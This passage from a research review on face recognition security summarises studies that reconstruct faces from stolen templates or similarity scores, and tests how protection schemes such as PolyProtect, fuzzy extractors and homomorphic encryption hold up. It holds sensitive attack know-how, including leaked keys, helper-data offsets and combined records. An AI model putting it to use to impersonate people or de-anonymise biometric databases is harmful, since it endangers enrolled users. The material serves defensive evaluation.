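| AgeDB-30, large age gaps | 64.38% (87.42%) | 41.64% (76.88%) | 30.86% (69.95%) |

Making the threshold a hundred times stricter removed a quarter of the attacker's successes on LFW and about half on the other two collections, but it also locked out many genuine users. On AgeDB-30, the systems rejected 30% of real photographs at the strictest setting, a rate few operators would tolerate at a login screen.

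When the extractor changes, these faces lose a far smaller share of their matches than Keller and colleagues' faces, which lost between a third and a half of their different-image matches. Results depend heavily on the method, and a single search without the additional steps passed only 28% of the tests on LFW at a FAR of 0.01%.

In *Breaking High Confidence*, published in August 2026, Kim, Paik and colleagues tested an attack at FARs as low as one in a million. The attacker submits pictures to the system and uses the similarity scores it returns, without needing a stolen template. From at most 100 scores per victim, the attack estimates the victim's vector in a different, publicly available extractor, then inverts that estimate.

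One target was Amazon Rekognition, which scores matches from 0 to 100. Its default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends at least 99 for law enforcement. At 99, Rekognition accepted 92.80% of the reconstructed faces on LFW, 95.24% on CFP-FP and 96.87% on AgeDB. When the researchers reproduced an earlier attack with the same number of scores, Rekognition accepted 0.33% on LFW. Against three open-source systems whose extractors the attacker could not inspect, the new attack succeeded 32.63% to 89.27% of the time on LFW at a FAR of one in a million.

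These tests use the same image, so the age gaps in AgeDB made no difference to the attacker. The threshold for a false match rate of one in a million is also an estimate, because LFW, CFP-FP and AgeDB have too few pairs of different people to measure such a rare error. Kim and colleagues drew 4,096 people from another collection 1,000 times and averaged the resulting thresholds. Each draw gives about 8.4 million pairs, of which only about eight should match by mistake. At looser settings, where they could check this method, its thresholds were often at least as strict as the correct ones, so the success rates are probably not inflated.

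A thief with a stolen template doesn't have to estimate the vector from scores. When Kim and colleagues gave their inversion network exact vectors, it reached an "inversion precision" of 0.978, which appears to be the average cosine similarity between each original vector and the vector of the reconstructed image. The strict thresholds for the open-source extractors were between 0.52 and 0.55. If 0.978 is that average, a strict threshold would do little to stop a thief from using a reconstructed image to get into the breached system. Jung and colleagues' results are a better guide for a system that enrolled a different photograph of the same person.

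Many of the reconstructed faces in the August study did not look like the victims, even though some scored higher than a second real photograph. An operator can't assume that a face with a score of 99 would convince a human guard.

Hiding the scores would stop an outsider from using this attack, but not an employee who can see them. The attack also depends on the two extractors measuring similarity in much the same way. The success rate fell to 0.13% against an experimental extractor whose similarities differ more from those of public extractors.

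### Cameras and liveness checks

All of these studies fed image files to the software. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel say outright that their attacker bypasses the camera. Kim and colleagues point out that printing could distort a reconstructed face and that a check for a live person might reject it, but they tested neither.

*Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021), a survey of attempts to fool face recognition cameras, describes most systems as inherently vulnerable to replayed videos of a face. It describes the success rate of classic video attacks as low when countermeasures are in place. This is a general judgement about recordings of real people, and reconstructed faces could succeed more or less often.

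Few measured results exist for reconstructions. Dong and colleagues tested three liveness services, also with uploaded files. In the August study, Amazon's face detector accepted all the reconstructions, but a face detector checks only that a picture contains a face. Some researchers have presented reconstructions to real cameras, on screens and on paper, and found systems vulnerable. A camera without a liveness check is much easier to fool than one with a good check, so results for one don't carry over to the other.

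The published acceptance rates are therefore upper limits on how often a thief would get past a well-defended camera. A thief who only wants to find out whose record it is doesn't need to get past the camera.

### Weaknesses the studies share

Much of the evidence comes from the same 5,749 people in LFW. Keller and colleagues and Rahimi and colleagues both took their users from it, and Shen and colleagues tested GMoE-FTI only on LFW. Shahreza and colleagues added MOBIO and AgeDB, but too few studies use such varied data.

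LFW has also become an easy benchmark. Its real photographs match 97% of the time at a FAR of 0.01%, so a reconstruction with sizeable errors may match as well. Jung and colleagues' success rate at the same FAR fell from 73% on LFW to 31% on AgeDB-30. A rate measured only on LFW may therefore be too high for someone who enrolled ten years ago.

Few studies report success by demographic group. The GMoE-FTI and partial-template papers each give one rate for a whole collection, which could hide large differences between groups. Extractors don't distinguish people equally well within every group. Bhatta and colleagues measured the gap between same-person and different-person scores in units of the scores' spread. For their most accurate network, the gap ranged from 8.1 for white women to 9.8 for African-American men. These figures don't show whose faces are easier to reconstruct, but they are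 a reason to check whether reconstruction success differs by group.

The false accept rate (FAR) is an imperfect baseline because it usually comes from random pairs of people, who often differ in sex, age or ethnicity. A reconstruction that got only these three traits right would match the victim more often than a random stranger would, without showing anything else about the victim. Comparing the match rate of reconstructions with that of strangers of the victim's sex, age and ethnicity would show how much of the success comes from the individual face.

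Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. Kim and colleagues list earlier attacks on LFW with their success rates and FARs, but do not distinguish between same-image and different-image tests. The right-hand column below shows results for three of these attacks on the same test at the same FAR.

| Attack | Rate in the list | What that rate measures | Different image, FAR of 0.1% |
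|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 98.00% | Same image, FAR of 0.1% | 29.37% |
| Mai and colleagues | 95.20% | Same image, FAR of 0.1% | 58.05% |
| Jung and colleagues | 73.04% | Different image, FAR of 0.01% | **92.13%** |

The attack that looks weakest in the list has the highest rate in the last column, even though it was the only one whose reconstructions had to match in unfamiliar extractors. It is also listed as black-box, but the 73.04% rate comes from an attacker with white-box access. Even the last column doesn't rank the attacks fairly, because Dong and colleagues attacked a much less accurate extractor.

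## How other protection schemes hold up

Fuzzy commitment fails because a thief can try strangers' faces offline, and a single match reveals the whole binary template. Other schemes store different data and fail in different ways. Whether a thief can reconstruct faces from a stolen database often depends on what else the thief took.

| Scheme | What the system stores | What must stay secret |
|---|---|---|
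| BioHashing and MLP-Hash | Bits computed from the feature vector with a random key | The key |
| PE-MIU | Blocks of the feature vector in a random order | The seed that determines the order |
| PolyProtect | Numbers computed from the vector with a formula | The formula, unless the operator chooses it carefully |
| Lattice-based fuzzy extractors | A hash and helper data | Nothing, if the design works |
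| Snapper-FE | Hashes and the keys used to compute them | Nothing, if the design works |
| Homomorphic encryption | The encrypted feature vector | The decryption key |

### Transformed templates when the key leaks too

Many schemes transform the feature vector with a random key and compare the transformed vectors directly. ISO/IEC 30136, the international standard for testing such schemes, defines a full-disclosure scenario in which the attacker knows the algorithm and all its secrets.

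Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel gave their attacker this knowledge. They trained networks to reconstruct a face directly from a protected template, without first recovering the feature vector. Besides BioHashing, they attacked MLP-Hash, which passes the vector through a neural network with random weights and turns the output into bits, and encrypted templates, which the attacker decrypted with a stolen key. Decryption returns the vector with its numbers slightly rounded, so the last column of the table shows roughly how well the attack works on unprotected templates. All the figures are for the same-image test at a FAR of 0.1%.

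| Extractor and photo collection | BioHashing | MLP-Hash | Encryption with a stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, LFW | 92.69% | 77.51% | 95.92% |
| ArcFace, AgeDB | 62.47% | 36.37% | 82.35% |
| ElasticFace, LFW | 92.79% | 77.10% | 93.91% |
| ElasticFace, AgeDB | 76.81% | 45.34% | 82.10% |
| HRNet, LFW | 68.29% | 30.83% | 73.51% |
| HRNet, AgeDB | 44.57% | 11.80% | 53.43% |

BioHashing gave little protection on LFW once the key had leaked. MLP-Hash worked better, and on AgeDB it prevented between 45% and 78% of the reconstructions that would otherwise have succeeded. These rates come from attacks using one kind of network, so a better attack might recover more.

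A secret key makes a much bigger difference in PE-MIU, which cuts the vector into blocks and shuffles them. Terhörst and colleagues designed it to hide traits such as a person's sex, not as a full template protection scheme. In *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection* (2023), Osorio-Roig, Gerlitz and colleagues fed shuffled vectors to an inversion network trained on unshuffled ones, simulating an attacker who didn't know the block order. With 32 blocks, ArcFace accepted 0.11% of the reconstructed faces at a FAR of 0.1%, about the rate at which it would accept a stranger's face. With four blocks, it accepted 19.22%.

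Most of that 19% probably came from shuffles that left at least two of the four blocks in place, which happens about 29% of the time when the shuffle is random. When the researchers moved only two blocks, ArcFace accepted 60.58% of the faces, and when they moved all four, it accepted 0.03%.

An attacker who knew the seed used to shuffle the blocks could put them back in order. Osorio-Roig and colleagues expect that nearly 100% of reconstructions would then succeed. They didn't test this, but it is hard to doubt because shuffling destroys no information.

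### PolyProtect: a formula with too many unknowns

PolyProtect, which Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel developed at the Idiap research institute in Switzerland, does destroy information. It replaces each group of numbers in the vector with a single number:

p = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + … + cₘvₘ^eₘ

The coefficients c and the exponents e form the key, which normally differs for each user. Neighbouring groups can overlap. In a small example, each group has two numbers and overlaps the next by one, the coefficients are 3 and −2, and the exponents are 2 and 1. The employee's vector (1, 2, 2) then gives 3 × 1² − 2 × 2 = −1 and 3 × 2² − 2 × 2 = 8, and the system stores (−1, 8).

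A thief who knows the key has two equations for three unknowns, so the solution isn't unique, but the thief only needs one that is close enough to her vector. Both (0, 0.5, −3.625) and (−1, 2, 2) give (−1, 8), as hers does. The first has a similarity of −0.57 to hers, while the second has a similarity of 0.78, which is enough to pass as her at the FaceNet thresholds.

The overlap between groups determines how many equations the thief gets. A 512-number vector split into groups of five gives a protected template of 103 numbers if the groups don't overlap, 255 if neighbouring groups share three numbers, and 508 if they share four. A longer template retains more information about the face, which helps both the system and the thief.

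### The trade-off in an aid project

Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off for a system for identifying aid recipients in *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*. They work at Idiap, the International Committee of the Red Cross, and Simprints, which runs biometric field projects. They assumed that someone might steal a phone with all its templates and keys. They recall that the Taliban seized biometric devices the US Army had left in Afghanistan and used them to find out who had dealt with the Americans.

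The study used photographs of 942 people from a project in Ethiopia and groups of seven numbers. The table gives the results at a FAR of 0.1%. The third column covers the case where a stranger trying to log in also has the victim's key. The last column shows how often a numerical solver recovered a vector close enough to pass as the original.

| Numbers shared by neighbouring groups | TAR, key secret | TAR, key stolen | Vectors recovered |
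|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 95.97% | – | – |
| 0 | 97.26% | 92.80% | 0% |
| 2 | 98.07% | 93.99% | 0% |
| 4 | 98.51% | 95.05% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 98.54% | 95.76% | 34.59% |
| 6 | 98.98% | 96.05% | 98.20% |

PolyProtect seems to improve accuracy in the second column because the key works like a second password. A stranger's vector goes through a different formula, which pushes it further from the victim's. That advantage largely disappears once the key leaks. Since the recovery rates assume the thief has the key, the third column is the fairer comparison.

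An overlap of four looks like a good compromise on these figures, with almost no vectors recovered and little loss of accuracy, but later results with a stronger solver cast doubt on it.

### A better solver and better keys

In *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (May 2026), Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel changed only how the attack measures closeness. The older solver looked for a vector whose protected version was at the smallest straight-line distance from the stolen template. The new one maximises the cosine similarity between the two instead. Because cosine similarity ignores length, the new solver doesn't try to recover the vector's length.

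The new solver came closer to the original vectors at every overlap. The table gives its results for groups of five numbers at a FAR of 0.1%, using iResNet100, an extractor trained by ArcFace's method. Multi-PIE contains studio photographs, SOTERIA contains phone videos, and iCarB-Face contains infrared videos of drivers in a car.

| Photo collection and overlap | Recovered, random keys | Recovered, selected keys | Genuine users rejected, random keys | Genuine users rejected, selected keys |
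|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-PIE, 0 | 85.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 8.3% |
| Multi-PIE, 3 | 98.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| SOTERIA, 0 | 96.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| SOTERIA, 3 | 99.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| iCarB-Face, 0 | 68.5% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| iCarB-Face, 3 | 99.2% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 5.8% |

With random keys, the solver recovered most vectors even without overlap, a setting in which the humanitarian study had recovered none. The two studies used different group sizes and photographs, so these rates don't carry over directly to the Ethiopian system. The attacker in the May study also started from unrealistically good guesses, based on the vectors under attack. Even so, the limits of the old solver now explain the zero recovery rates in the humanitarian study better than the strength of PolyProtect does.

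Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues propose testing each key before using it. For every new user, a program picks a random key, protects the vector and runs the solver against the result. If the solver's output is anywhere near the original vector, the program discards the key and tries another. This brought recovery below 1% with iResNet100 and to between 0.2% and 4.4% with another extractor, EdgeFace.

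The system then rejects more genuine users. The loss is smallest at an overlap of three, which the researchers recommend. At an overlap of four, the program couldn't find a suitable key for everyone. Key selection had little effect on whether someone could link two templates of the same person made with different keys.

Finding a key is slow. With iResNet100 and an overlap of three, the program discarded an average of 442 keys per person and took about 30 minutes. A less demanding test cut the time to 13 minutes, and the solver's success rate at a FAR of 0.01% stayed below 1%.

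The researchers used the same solver to choose the keys and to test them, which is the weak point in this evidence. They gave it new starting guesses for the final test, but a different kind of solver could still succeed where this one fails. PolyProtect has already appeared safe once, then proved mostly recoverable after a change in how the solver measures distance.

### One key for everybody

Separate keys make it harder for aid agencies to detect people who register twice to collect more than their share. If the same person enrols under two keys, the two protected templates look like different people. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel found in *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (October 2026) that a duplicate check would miss about 90% of such cases. With one key for the whole system, the check would work about as well as on unprotected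 vectors.

One bad shared key would expose everyone. When the researchers picked shared keys at random, the solver recovered between 91% and 100% of the vectors at a FAR of 0.1%. When they reused keys that had passed the test for one person, it recovered between 0.5% and 3.4%. When they searched for keys using random numbers in place of faces, it recovered only 0.1% to 1.1%. An operator could therefore avoid the half-hour wait by preparing keys in advance.

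The search also showed that good keys always have a small coefficient for the unsquared number and a large one for the squared number, probably because the squared term would otherwise be too small to matter much. In a vector of 512 numbers with a length of 1, a typical number is about 0.04, its square is about 0.002 and its higher powers are smaller still. If the coefficients are similar in size, the unsquared term is more than 20 times larger than the squared one, so the protected number is close to a multiple of one number from the vector. A good key gives the squared term more weight, and squaring also hides whether a number was positive or negative.

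Even with a perfect shared key, a thief who has the key can check whether a known person is in the database. The thief uses the key to protect the vector of that person's photograph, then looks for a match among the stolen templates. This requires no inversion, and it is close to what the Taliban reportedly did with the captured devices.

### Why lattice-based helper data leaks

Fuzzy extractors are designed to need no secret other than the face itself. Like fuzzy commitment, they store a hash and helper data. The versions that Prabhakar and colleagues studied work directly on the numbers in the feature vector instead of converting them to bits, and they correct errors with a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

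For example, suppose a number line has grid points at 0, 10, 20 and so on, and one number in the employee's enrolled vector is 23. The nearest grid point is 20, so the system stores the offset, −3, and a hash of 23. Her next picture gives 27. Adding the offset gives 24, which rounds to 20, and subtracting the offset from 20 gives 23 again, so the hash matches.

A thief who has the offset can infer that the number could be 23, but also 13, 33 or −7. The offset would reveal little if the numbers in real vectors were spread evenly over thousands of grid points, but if nearly all of them lie between −5 and 5, the nearest grid point is almost always 0, and the offset is then the original number with its sign reversed. An operator can't fix this with a much finer grid, because the numbers from a second picture of the same person would then round to the wrong points.

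Something similar happened in Facial-FE, a 2021 scheme. When it used the E8 lattice, most of the grid coordinates were zero, so the helper data contained much of the original vector.

Picking the grid point at random, as fuzzy commitment does, doesn't hide the offset. If the system picks 70, it stores 70 − 23 = 47, which is 3 below the nearest grid point, 50, so the offset of −3 can still be read. With many dimensions, the offset can be recovered only approximately, but still accurately enough to leak information.

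The helper data can also leak information that lets an attacker rule people out. When shifted by the stored offset, pictures of the right person usually round to the same grid point, while pictures of someone else often round to several different ones. Prabhakar and colleagues estimated how uncertain an attacker with the CelebA photographs would be about the stored secret. For Facial-FE with the 24-dimensional Leech lattice, the uncertainty fell from about 5 bits to 0.06. They caution that these figures show only the relative loss, because CelebA has just about 10,000 people.

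### PIPE

Prabhakar and colleagues built an attack called PIPE to find out whether the leak was large enough to reconstruct faces. They trained a diffusion model on helper data from 9,177 people in CelebA and tested the attack on 1,000 others. The table shows how often the reconstructed face's vector was close enough to the original photograph's vector, at a threshold with a FAR of 0.6%. The middle column is for an earlier inversion network from Otroshi Shahreza, Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel.

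| Protection | Earlier inversion network | PIPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 100% |
| Facial-FE, E8 lattice | 81.8% | **99.8%** |
| Facial-FE, Leech lattice | 19.3% | **65.1%** |
| Facial-FE, Leech lattice, random grid point | 0.8% | **66.5%** |
| Snapper-FE | 0.5% | 0.4% |

These figures come from the paper's 2026 revision. PIPE did about as well on photographs from LFW and another collection, although it was trained only on CelebA.

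Random grid points stopped the earlier network almost completely, so the scheme would have seemed safe to anyone who tested only that attack. PIPE reached 66.5% because its designers first removed most of the effect of the random choice. The reconstructions were small (64 by 64 pixels), and the researchers compared them only with the original photographs.

### Snapper-FE stores only hashes and keys

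Prabhakar and colleagues propose Snapper-FE as a replacement. It rounds the vector to the nearest grid point and hashes the result, without storing an offset. In the number-line example, 23 becomes 20, and the system stores only a hash of 20 and the public key used to compute that hash. The real scheme compresses the vector to 504 numbers, divides it into 21 blocks of 24 and hashes each block separately. At login, at least four of the 21 hashes must match.

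Without an offset, nothing corrects a picture that falls on the wrong side of a boundary. In the employee's second picture, which has 27 in place of 23, the 27 now rounds to 30 and gives a different hash. On CelebA, the TAR fell from 91.1% for unprotected vectors to 83.5%, and the FAR rose from 0.6% to 4.0%. Taking several pictures at each login and going by the majority helped. In a separate test with 25 pictures, the TAR reached 93.4% and the FAR fell to 1.3%.

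PIPE succeeded against only 0.4% of Snapper-FE records, no better than guessing. The researchers also prove that the hashes look random to an attacker if every block is hard enough to guess, even for someone who knows all the earlier blocks. They measure this difficulty as min-entropy, which depends on the probability of a block's most likely value.

The researchers didn't measure the min-entropy of real faces, but their error rate limits how high it can be. If 4% of strangers match in at least four blocks, strangers match in at least 0.16 blocks on average, or 0.76% of the time per block. That is about 1 in 2⁷, so at least one block must have no more than about 7 bits of min-entropy. With Snapper-FE's 32-bit hashes, the proof guarantees nothing unless every block has almost 39 bits, so its assumption fails at the settings they tested.

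The failed attacks are therefore the main evidence for Snapper-FE's security. PIPE and the older methods rely on a pattern that connects the stored data to the face, and a good hash leaves none. Guessing with strangers' faces, which broke fuzzy commitment, doesn't need such a pattern. At a FAR of 4%, one stranger in 25 would get into a given account.

Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that accepting a match on only four blocks can make impersonation easier, and they leave studying such attacks to future work. They argue that this doesn't directly reduce privacy. But the two risks are hard to separate completely, because a stranger whose face opens an account probably resembles the account's owner in some way. They suggest raising the threshold by retraining the extractor so that its vectors fit the grid better, or by combining the face with another biometric.

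### When several records of one person leak

As with BioHashing, several stolen records of one person can reveal more than a single record does.

Each PolyProtect template adds equations for the same unknowns. In the humanitarian system, one template without overlap gives 74 equations for 512 unknowns, while seven templates with different keys give 518. Stragapede and colleagues found that combining more templates made recovery more likely at a given overlap, even with the older solver. The two 2026 PolyProtect studies report no such test for selected keys, so their low recovery rates apply to a single stolen template.

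Prabhakar and colleagues showed a more complete failure in a scheme they call Randomized FE, which draws a new random lattice for each record. One record gives 120 equations for 180 unknowns, which leaves many possible vectors. Two records of the same photograph give 240 equations, and with these the researchers recovered the enrolled vector exactly for all 1,000 photographs they tried.

In both experiments, all the records of a person came from the same photograph. That could happen if someone uploads one passport picture to several services, or if an operator keeps the original vector and issues new templates from it. A new photograph gives a slightly different vector, so the equations no longer agree exactly. Taking a new picture at every enrolment should make combined records less useful to an attacker, though neither study measured by how much.

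### Homomorphic encryption depends on where the key is

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. For example, the server can add an encrypted 2 to an encrypted 3 and get an encrypted 5 without decrypting any of them. It can compare a new face with the stored templates in the same way, so the templates stay encrypted.

A thief who steals an encrypted database can't reconstruct anything from it without the key. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel reconstructed faces from decrypted templates about as well as a similar network had from unprotected vectors. Operators often use one key for all users, so stealing it exposes the whole database.

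The key therefore has to be kept somewhere the thief doesn't reach. Rahimi and colleagues assume the sensor holds it, rather than the part of the system that compares templates. *IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) puts the encrypted database on one server and the key on another. The first server calculates the encrypted similarity scores, and the second decrypts them and reports the best match.

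This arrangement is now fast enough for large systems. Many earlier schemes were hundreds of times slower than a search without encryption. IDFace searches a million encrypted templates in 126 milliseconds, about twice as long as an unprotected search takes. It saves time by turning the largest numbers in each vector into 1 or −1 and the rest into 0, which lowers recognition accuracy by less than one percentage point. The simplified vectors must therefore retain most of the information about identity, so the simplification is unlikely to protect anyone if the key leaks.

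Separating the servers works best against a thief who copies the database and leaves. In IDFace, the database server receives each new vector unencrypted, both at enrolment and during identification. An intruder who stayed on that server could collect the vectors of everyone who used the system during that time, without needing the key.

Some operators also lack separate servers. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues ruled out homomorphic encryption for aid distribution partly because nobody could guarantee safe storage for the key in a volatile area.

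Even if the key stays secret, an attacker can recover encrypted templates from a system's repeated accept or reject decisions, as Rahimi and colleagues did. This attack requires live queries rather than a stolen database, so limits on login attempts still matter.
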